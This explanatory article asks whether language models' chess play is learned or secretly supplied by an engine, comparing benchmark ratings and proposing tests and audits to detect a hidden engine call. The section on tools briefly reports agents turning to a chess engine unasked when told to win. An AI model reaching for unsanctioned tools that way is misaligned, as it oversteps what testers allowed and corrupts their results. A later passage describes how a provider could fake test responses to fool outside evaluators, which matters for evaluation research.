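Bhaskar and colleagues gave three general-purpose models, each on its high reasoning setting, the same 32-game test as Queen. The ratings approximate Lichess blitz ratings. The second column shows roughly how many points each rating represents under the Elo formula, and the last two columns come from 1,000 tactical puzzles.

| Model, high reasoning | Rating | Approximate points out of 32 | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line |
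|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 10 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 7.5 | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 3 | 53.5% | 35.6% |

On the same scale, the median FIDE Master (a title below grandmaster) is rated 2470. Either of the top two ratings could be off by about 175 points by chance, so Gemini's lead over Sol may not be real. The researchers wanted to run more games, but one game with Sol often cost more than $15.

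A public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes newer models. It estimates ratings for Lichess's slower games. These were some of its entries in November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
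| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | 735 | 490–980 | 14 | 98.4% |

The best general models therefore play like strong club players, well over a thousand points below Stockfish at full strength. As in 2023, their play is too weak to suspect that a full-strength engine chooses all their moves. Their illegal moves are also evidence against a weakened engine choosing them. Claude's first attempt at a move was illegal about once in 55 moves, while the engines on the same leaderboard made no illegal moves.

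Nineteen language model entries rank above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, all of them reasoning models released in November 2025 or later. People who suspected an engine in 2023 could correctly point out for the next two years that newer models played worse. That is still true of models that answer without reasoning. The best entry marked "no thinking", GPT-5.2, is rated 645, almost a thousand points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

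The improvement was recent and fast. In 2025, every model in ChessArena was weaker than Maia-1100, which imitates players rated around 1100. In *LLM Chess*, the strongest rated model was OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, at 758. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com.

*LLM Chess* also tested 44 models against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. The low win rate of the non-reasoning models is mostly due to failures to follow the test program's instructions, such as never submitting a valid move, which lost them 71.9% of their games. The random player checkmated them in only 2.8%, and most of the rest were draws.

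Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, run another public comparison called Game Arena. o3 won the opening exhibition in August 2025, beating Grok 4–0 in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. An exhibition of a few short matches is a poor way to rank models. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised a separate ranking based on more than a hundred games between each pair of models. The organisers later reported more than 40 games per pair, according to Chessdom.

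Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that ranking by February 2026. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models, but Gemini models are also at the top of chessbenchllm.

### Why the ratings don't match

Three models appear in both of the first two tables, on the same reasoning setting:

| Model, high reasoning | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm | Difference |
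|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 1587 | 484 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 735 | 1087 |

The three differences vary too much for one scale to simply run higher than the other, so a tester can't convert ratings by subtracting a constant. Luck can't explain Luna's result either, because Luna scored about three points in those 32 games, and a player whose true rating on the first scale was 735 would be expected to score less than a hundredth of a point in total.

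The opponents may explain part of the gap. The weakest engine that Bhaskar and colleagues used had a rating of 1978, so a model's rating in their test depends on how often it takes points from strong opponents. chessbenchllm uses a wider range of opponents, from a random mover, assigned a rating of 400, through versions of Maia to a stronger engine called Eubos. A model that sometimes beats strong engines but sometimes loses to weak ones could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

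The models also received different information. Bhaskar and colleagues sent the current and earlier positions as FEN lines, and started every game from one of two standard openings. chessbenchllm sends a FEN line, a board drawn in text characters, the list of moves and the model's own earlier reasoning. It allows one retry after an illegal move, and the model forfeits the game after a second. How a test program handles illegal moves matters a good deal, because at Luna's rate of 98.4% legal moves, about 48% of 40-move games would include at least one illegal first attempt.

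*LLM Chess* uses a third scale, based on Chess.com. Models play an engine called Dragon, whose lowest level is rated 250, and each further level adds 125. o3 is rated 758 on LLM Chess at its low setting and 1334 on chessbenchllm, which doesn't list a setting. The separate ChessBench project rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, about a thousand points below its rating on either test above. Kaggle's ranking is based on games between language models, so it ranks them against each other but doesn't show how they would do against people.

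Old ratings can't be compared with new ones either. GPT-4 is rated 6 on chessbenchllm, where ratings can go below zero, and 1305 in Acher's 2023 games, but the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 got worse. Similarly, GPT-5.6-Luna's rating of 1822 is higher than the 1750 Acher found for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but Luna is far behind on the one list that includes both.

These numbers also don't predict results against people very well. chessbenchllm's developer expects language models to do worse against human players, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

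### What happens when a model reasons for longer

A server that sends every recognisable chess position to an engine should get equally good moves whatever reasoning setting the customer chooses. On chessbenchllm, the setting often makes an enormous difference:

| Model | Rating at each reasoning setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal 201, medium 1085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | medium 623, high 1963 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal 328, low 649, medium 1866, high 1755 |
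| GPT-5.5 | none 103, low 523, medium 464, high 378, extra high 501 |

The cost of GPT-5's games also rose from less than a cent each to about $2.50, because customers pay for the reasoning text. GPT-5.5 is an exception because some reasoning helped it but more brought no further gain, so a higher reasoning setting doesn't guarantee better chess.

An engine can't have chosen all of Gemini 3 Flash's moves at the medium setting, because 2.1% of its first attempts were still illegal. Its jump from 649 to 1866 could look as if the provider connects an engine only at the higher settings, or as if the model calls one partway through its reasoning, but an engine call that failed that often would be a strange design.

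Pleiss and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning more closely by giving GPT-5 the same 1,500 positions at minimal and at moderate reasoning effort. The extra reasoning cut its average centipawn loss by 72%. The table breaks this down by the three kinds of position described earlier. Illegal moves again count as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, and figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and percentages.

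| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens per move, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known openings | about 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
| After random moves | about 493 | about 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Random placements | about 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 |

In the random placements, GPT-5 used the equivalent of about 51 pages of text on a single move and still lost three pawns' worth of value on average. Leela's average loss was at most 0.54 pawns in each of the three sets.

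A hidden engine call wouldn't produce this pattern. Passing a position to an engine takes the same few tokens whether the position is familiar or bizarre, and the reply should be good in both cases. A server could let the model write its 51 pages and then replace its move with the engine's, which would explain the length of the text but not why the replacement was so bad. A weakened engine doesn't explain the pattern much better, because Stockfish's random errors don't become 25 times as large when the pieces stand on unusual squares.

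An engine could still have supplied the moves in known openings, where GPT-5 did very well. But a language model needs an engine least in those positions, because they are the ones it is most likely to have seen in its training text.

Some of the extra tokens may be due to the many checks in the random placements rather than to unfamiliarity. This difference matters for a theory of how language models generalise, but much less for whether a hidden engine chooses the moves, because an engine would produce no written reasoning in either case.

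Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in known openings but only 3.8% in random placements. The order reverses in absolute terms, with each 1,000 tokens reducing the loss by about 12 centipawns in known openings and about 32 in random placements. The researchers preferred percentages because the starting losses were so different. That is a fair reason, but their conclusion about memory depends on this choice, so it is less secure than the basic finding that GPT-5 plays much better when it writes more.

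### Reading the model's working

Testers of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw only the move. A reasoning model may also show the lines it considered, so a tester can check whether the move follows from them. Suppose the model writes that a knight defends e5 when the knight is on the other side of the board, then plays a move that makes sense only if e5 is defended. The misreading explains the bad move, and an engine with the correct position would have had no reason to play it.

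Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes model solutions of this kind for its *Chess Puzzles* benchmark (2025). The benchmark has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. To create them, a program played six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, so the positions don't come from any published game.

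A full-strength engine behind a model would find nearly all of these moves, since Stockfish supplied the answers. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%, so these models were evidently not passing the positions to a strong engine. Five human players, rated 1700 to 2400, each tried about 20 of the puzzles and got between 40% and 75% right.

Bhaskar and colleagues gave each model chess puzzles and asked for its move and the line of play it expected to follow. In about 16% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a sound move but made a mistake later in its line, and Sol did the same in about 17%. Stockfish reports an expected line along with its move, so these mistakes would be rare if a server passed on the engine's whole analysis, but they could occur if it inserted only the move.

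Customers may not see all of a model's working, because a provider can show only a summary or leave out a step such as a call to another program. The model may also have chosen its move before writing its reasons. Working that never mentions an engine is therefore weaker evidence that the model chose its own move than a mistake in the working that leads directly to a mistake on the board.

The same caution applies to fluent chess talk. Kelly writes that the Gemini models' displayed "thoughts" reveal strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Chess books often discuss these ideas, so a model can write about them whether or not they determined its move. Good moves and good explanations can evidently come from different parts of a system. Queen played better moves than Sol but scored lower for using chess concepts correctly in its explanations, 2.76 out of 5 against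 Sol's 3.61, though Sol itself was the judge.

### When the model has tools

A chess engine can affect a result even when it isn't hidden. Many current models can run code, and some can use the internet. Free engines are easy to find, and a capable model can also write a simple one. In some tests, agents that were supposed to win a game have turned to an engine without being asked.

A result therefore means little unless the report states which tools the model had. The name of the model isn't enough, because people use the same model in at least three ways:

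- **A chat product**, such as ChatGPT, surrounds the model with the company's own instructions and often with web search and code execution. The company may change these at any time, and the user may not see when the model uses them.
- **A bare programming interface** takes a request from the tester's software and returns the model's reply. The tester normally decides which tools to offer in the request, and can offer none.
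- **An agent with a computer** can run commands, read files and install programs, sometimes for hours. Whether it can get hold of an engine depends on how the tester set up the machine and its internet connection.

A screenshot of ChatGPT winning a game is weak evidence of how well the model plays, even if everyone involved is honest. The benchmarks above are more useful because their developers describe what the model could use:

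| Test | What the model receives | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Current and earlier positions as FEN | None in the published prompt |
| chessbenchllm | Position, list of moves, its own earlier reasoning | None in the published description |
| *LLM Chess* | Instructions, then whatever it requests | Show the board, list the legal moves, make a move |
| Kaggle's 2025 ranking, according to Chessdom | Text only | None |
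| Epoch AI | Position as FEN | Submit the answer |

The models in *LLM Chess* call tools, but the list of legal moves they get this way doesn't show which move is good. With a code interpreter, a model could search thousands of positions. Because tools differ this much, a report should list every tool, state whether the model had internet access, and ideally include a log of the model's tool calls.

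A model that writes its own search program during a game shows programming skill and probably some knowledge of chess, but the program does the calculating. By the test in the previous section, the tester would have to play the games again without the program to find out how well the model chooses moves by itself. Both results are useful, as long as the report doesn't present success with the program as evidence of how well the model chooses moves by itself.

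The cleanest test of a current model is to query it through a bare interface, without tools, and record the reasoning setting. This rules out open use of an engine, but not a hidden engine.

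## How can a hidden call be detected in a closed model?

Outsiders have probably lost the chance to run new tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave its shutdown date as 28 September 2026. By 18 November, OpenAI had dropped the model from the list of upcoming shutdowns, probably because it had been shut down, but the new page doesn't list past shutdowns, so it can't confirm this. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Microsoft, which sold access to its own copy, had set a retirement date of 11 November 2025.

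When OpenAI announced the model in July 2023, it wrote that it had no plans to publicly release new models on its completion interface, so it is unlikely to offer a similar replacement. The outside checks below therefore apply mainly to completion models from other providers, though some also work on chat models. They are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Response time

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token, whether the position is easy or hard. An engine that searches to a fixed depth takes longer when the position is complicated. Slower replies in hard positions would therefore suggest an engine.

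The difference would be tiny, though. A weakened Stockfish probably needs only a few milliseconds per move, and the delay on a busy server varies by much more than that. Suppose hard positions add 5 milliseconds and the random variation has a standard deviation of 100. The number of requests needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (100 / 5)² ≈ 8,400

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 1.28 sets a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power).

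Response times can rule out only an engine that searches for noticeably longer in hard positions. Even 16,800 requests would not reveal an engine that the server gave the same time for every move. A difference in response times would be weak evidence of an engine, because longer game records take longer to process and some moves take more tokens to write. Timing is no use for reasoning models, which often write more when a position is hard.

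### Predicting the opponent's moves

Slatton noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict the move Stockfish played to punish the model's mistake. A hidden engine would also find that move, so the prediction doesn't show whether the model uses one. A tester could learn more by asking the model to predict a weak opponent's moves.

A completion model continues the game record for whichever player moves next. Given a game between beginners, it should often predict the beginner's actual move, including some of the blunders. A server that inserts Stockfish's choice would give a good move or one of Stockfish's random errors. In experiments by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, Stockfish matched the human move at most about 41% of the time, and Maia, which was trained on human games, at most about 53%. A tester would need about 180 positions to distinguish these rates.

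A high match rate would exclude Stockfish but not a hidden copy of Maia.

The tester can also raise the token limit and let the model write ten moves for both sides in one reply. If the server replaces only the first move with an engine's, the rest should be noticeably weaker.

### Half-written moves

Carlini's castling accident, in which the model added "-O" to a finished move, suggests a deliberate test. The tester picks a position in which Stockfish's top choice is a rook move, and ends the game record with "23. N". A text predictor should complete a knight move, while a crude server that pastes in the engine's move would produce something like "23. NRd8".

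A better-designed server could restrict the engine to knight moves, which the standard engine protocol allows. Alternatively, it could use the engine only for complete records and leave records that stop partway through a move to the language model. The language model would then play without help whenever the tester cut a move short. If the system chose poor squares for the knight in those cases but played well when the record ended normally, something other than the language model was probably supplying the normal moves.

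The cut has to fall between two of the model's tokens. A cut inside a token gives the model a kind of text it has rarely seen, so a bad reply might have nothing to do with chess. Running the same fragments through an open chess network would show how much the cutting alone weakens play.

### Records that already contain an illegal move

In this check, the tester inserts one impossible move into an otherwise normal game, such as a rook jumping over its own pawn, and adds a few ordinary moves after it. A text predictor can carry on, because nothing forces it to reject the record. Ordinary chess software has to do something about the illegal move:

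- It may refuse the game, leaving the server with no engine move to insert.
- It may stop reading at the illegal move and send the engine the position just before it. The reply would then make sense several moves earlier but not now.
- It may move the rook without checking, in which case the engine plays on normally.

Because of the last possibility, steady play after an illegal rook move doesn't rule out an engine. In a stricter test, one side captures the other's king and the game continues. Stockfish can't search a position with a missing king, so a sensible continuation would have to come from somewhere else.

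A collapse in the quality of play after an illegal move is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that an engine had stopped working or that a text predictor had lost track of the board. To distinguish the two, the tester should compare these game records with others that contain a strange but legal move at the same point. An engine should handle the strange legal moves and fail only on the illegal ones, while a text predictor would probably play worse after both.

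### Token probabilities

When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, its interface could return up to five alternatives for each token, along with their log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities (Willison, 2023, *LLM 0.11*). A move often takes several tokens, so the tester adds their log probabilities to get the log probability of the move. If "N", "f" and "3" have log probabilities of −0.22, −0.36 and −0.05, the total is −0.63, and the probability of Nf3 is e^(−0.63), or about 53%.

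If the language model chooses the moves, the tester can use these numbers to predict how often each move should appear when the request is repeated, and how those frequencies should change with the temperature, T. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1 should appear about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at 0.5. An engine's move pasted in afterwards wouldn't follow this rule.

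An illegal move, a comment or "1-0" among the alternatives to a model's chosen move suggests a text predictor, which will sometimes give these a little probability. An engine would normally list only legal moves.

This check also works if the language model requests a move from an engine and copies it into the reply. A model copying a move should give it a probability close to 100%, even when four moves are equally good, whereas a model choosing for itself would usually spread the probability among the four.

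A mismatch between the output and the listed probabilities would need careful interpretation, because the probabilities can be confusing even when no engine is involved. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user asked for a score from 1 to 10 and almost always got 8, although "8" was listed as far less probable than "7". The listed probabilities added up to only about one in 65 million, so nearly all of the probability must have been on something outside the list, and the user may have been reading the list for the wrong token.

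Tests also need to be repeated, because OpenAI's newer models of the time sometimes changed their top choice at random, even when users had done everything they could to prevent it, according to a post in *Logits_bias no longer fully working*, another thread on that forum. The thread is about a setting that raises or lowers the probability of chosen tokens, which could also be used to test for a hidden engine. If a tester blocks the first token of the model's most likely move, a language model should play a different move, while a server that pastes in an engine's move would still play the blocked one.

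Chat models can return probabilities as well. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes up to five alternatives per token on its chat interface.

Matching probabilities would make it very unlikely that the move was pasted in from Stockfish. They wouldn't rule out the separate set of chess weights that derefr suggested, because those weights would also produce genuine probabilities.

### A protocol with predictions fixed in advance

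These checks are more convincing together, provided the tester writes down the predictions before sending any requests. Otherwise the tester can too easily explain away a disappointing result. The table gives the predictions for a model that chooses its own moves and for a server that inserts moves from an ordinary engine.

| Check | Sample | Model chooses the move | Server inserts an engine's move |
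|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and absurd histories | 80 positions, each with both histories | Fewer solved after the absurd history | About the same number solved |
| Half-written moves | 40 positions | Completes a move by the named piece | Garbled text, or a sudden loss of strength |
| Weak players' moves | 180 positions | Matches the human about half the time | Matches 41% or less |
| Illegal records | 40 illegal, 40 strange but legal | Similar play after both | Failure only after the illegal moves |
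| Token probabilities | 20 positions, 200 requests at each of two temperatures | Frequencies follow the stated probabilities | Frequencies don't follow them, or one move is always near 100% |
| Response time | 8,400 easy and 8,400 hard positions | No difference | Possibly slower in hard positions |

The main test, in the first row, repeats Carlini's comparison of real histories with absurd invented ones, but with tighter controls. The tester takes puzzle positions from games played after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised them. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page listed that date as 1 September 2021. A program such as proofgame generates the invented histories. The tester checks that both histories also leave the same castling and *en passant* rights, keeps them about the same length, and scores only the model's first move.

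Carlini found that absurd histories cut the model's success roughly in half. If the true rates are 50% and 25%, the number of positions needed in each of two independent groups is:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.50 − 0.25)² ≈ 74

A slightly different version of the formula gives 77, so about 75 per group is enough for 90% power at the 5% level.

That calculation assumes different positions in each group. Using the same positions in both groups is better, because neither can end up with easier puzzles by luck, but it requires a different analysis. The tester ignores positions that the model solves both times or neither time, and compares the number solved only after the plausible history with the number solved only after the absurd one. If the history makes no difference, the two numbers should be about equal.

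Suppose that, out of 80 positions, the model solves 24 only after the plausible history and 4 only after the absurd one. If the choice of history made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 5,500 experiments. The number of positions needed depends on how often the two histories give the same result. It is about 55 if the model solves just 5% of positions only after the absurd history, and about 80 if success with one history is unrelated to success with the other.

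Naming one main test in advance also limits false alarms. Six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 26% chance of producing at least one.

The rest of the protocol concerns the choices that made earlier results hard to compare, several of which Acher listed in *Debunking the Chessboard*:

- **Model version.** The tester records the exact model name and the date of every request. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had no dated version that customers could lock, according to OpenAI, so the tester should finish within a few days and repeat some of the first requests at the end to see whether anything has changed.
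- **Settings.** The temperature is zero except in the probability check. The token limit leaves room for the longest move.
- **Retries.** The first reply counts, even if it is illegal or unreadable. The tester resends a request only after a network error and logs both attempts. Any repeat of an illegal move to see whether it recurs goes in a separate file.
- **Tools.** The request offers none. Stockfish runs only afterwards, on the tester's machine, to score the answers.
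- **Logging.** The tester publishes the full text of every request and reply, the returned probabilities, the times and the code.

The tester should also run the protocol on two systems whose workings are known, an open chess network with no engine and a server the tester has built with Stockfish hidden behind it. If the protocol can't distinguish between them, its result on a closed model can't be trusted.

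The six checks would have cost about $20. They need roughly 25,000 requests, two-thirds of them for the timing check. This assumes about 500 tokens per prompt and OpenAI's price of $1.50 per million input tokens.

### What a provider could imitate

An outside tester sees only text, probabilities and response times. If two systems return the same replies, with the same frequencies and delays, to everything the tester sends, no outside test can distinguish them. A provider could in principle run a chess engine, weaken its play when the earlier moves in the game are absurd, add a few illegal moves, and make up probabilities to match.

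Such a perfect imitation limits how confident testing can make us that the play is learned. The earlier sceptic gave learned play a 20% chance and an engine 80%. If one of those 80 points belonged to a perfect imitation, eliminating every other kind of engine would raise the odds of learned play to 20 to 1, or about 95%. More tests of the same kind couldn't raise them further, because the results would be the same under both remaining explanations.

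However, the sceptic would have good reason to give the imitation much less than one point. The provider would have had to anticipate tests that nobody had published, and Carlini ran his within four days of the model's release. It would also have had to know how a text predictor would respond to each strange game record. The easiest way to find out is to run a text predictor that plays chess well, and a company that had one would not need the engine.

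### Would somebody have talked?

According to derefr, Dynomight argued that everyone in the company would know about a hidden engine. Somebody would have to write the code, and other people would presumably review it, keep the servers running and investigate failed requests.

Suppose a hidden engine existed and each person who knew about it had a 1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that n people would keep the secret for three years is 0.99^(3n), which is 74% for ten people and 22% for fifty. If there was no engine, there was nothing to reveal, so silence was certain. Three years of silence therefore multiplies the odds that the model chooses its own moves by about 1.4 if ten people would have known about an engine, and by about 4.5 if fifty would have.

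The 1% is a guess, and OpenAI's employees had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes in *475 posts tagged “openai”*, described an exit agreement that barred former employees for life from criticising the company. People who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. If such terms reduced each person's annual chance of talking to 0.2%, the silence of fifty people would be only as strong evidence as the silence of ten at 1%.

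OpenAI's statements don't settle whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct uses a hidden engine. The model's product page doesn't mention chess or an engine, and it rates the model's intelligence "Low". That rating would be odd if OpenAI had added an engine to make the model look clever, but it dates from 2026, when the model was old. A short product page would probably leave out a hidden engine, and companies don't normally respond to theories on internet forums, so the lack of a denial is very weak evidence that an engine exists.

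OpenAI's disclosures about the chess games in GPT-4's training data suggest that its chess ability comes from training rather than a hidden engine. A commenter on Dynomight's blog claimed that an OpenAI employee had worked publicly on fine-tuning a model for chess, and guessed that the data later went into the company's general training set. The claim is second-hand, but if it is true, people at OpenAI talked fairly openly about teaching models chess.

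### Looking inside

A tester who has a model's weights needs hardly any of these checks and can replay the games on a computer with no internet connection and no chess engine. The software that runs the weights should be open to inspection. Some model files come with their own programs, so the tester should load only the weights. Running this test on a closed model requires the provider's cooperation.

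The provider could at least release server logs showing which programs ran between a request and its reply. An entry for a chess engine would settle the question, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence, because the company decides what to record and release. Outsiders could send requests at random times and check that each one appears in the logs, but that wouldn't show whether every program had been recorded. Logs from 2023 may also no longer exist.

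An independent audit would give much better evidence, as long as the auditor controls the experiment:

1. The company gives the auditor the weights, and the auditor records a digital fingerprint of the files.
2. The auditor runs them on an isolated machine, using positions that the company hasn't seen.
3. The auditor sends the same positions to the public service from an ordinary customer account.
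4. The auditor compares the moves and the token probabilities.

Without the third step, a company could hand over an honest model and keep serving customers a different system.

An audit could still resolve the 2023 dispute after the shutdown, if OpenAI has kept the weights. Acher published the text his program exchanged with the model, including more than 17,000 moves at temperature zero. An auditor could send the same prompts to the isolated weights and compare the replies. If the model chose its own moves, nearly all of the replies should match, apart from occasional random changes, and so should most of the 41 illegal replies that ended games at that setting. Thousands of replies should differ if an engine chose the moves. The auditor would also need evidence that the files date from 2023, because a company could train a new network to reproduce the published games.
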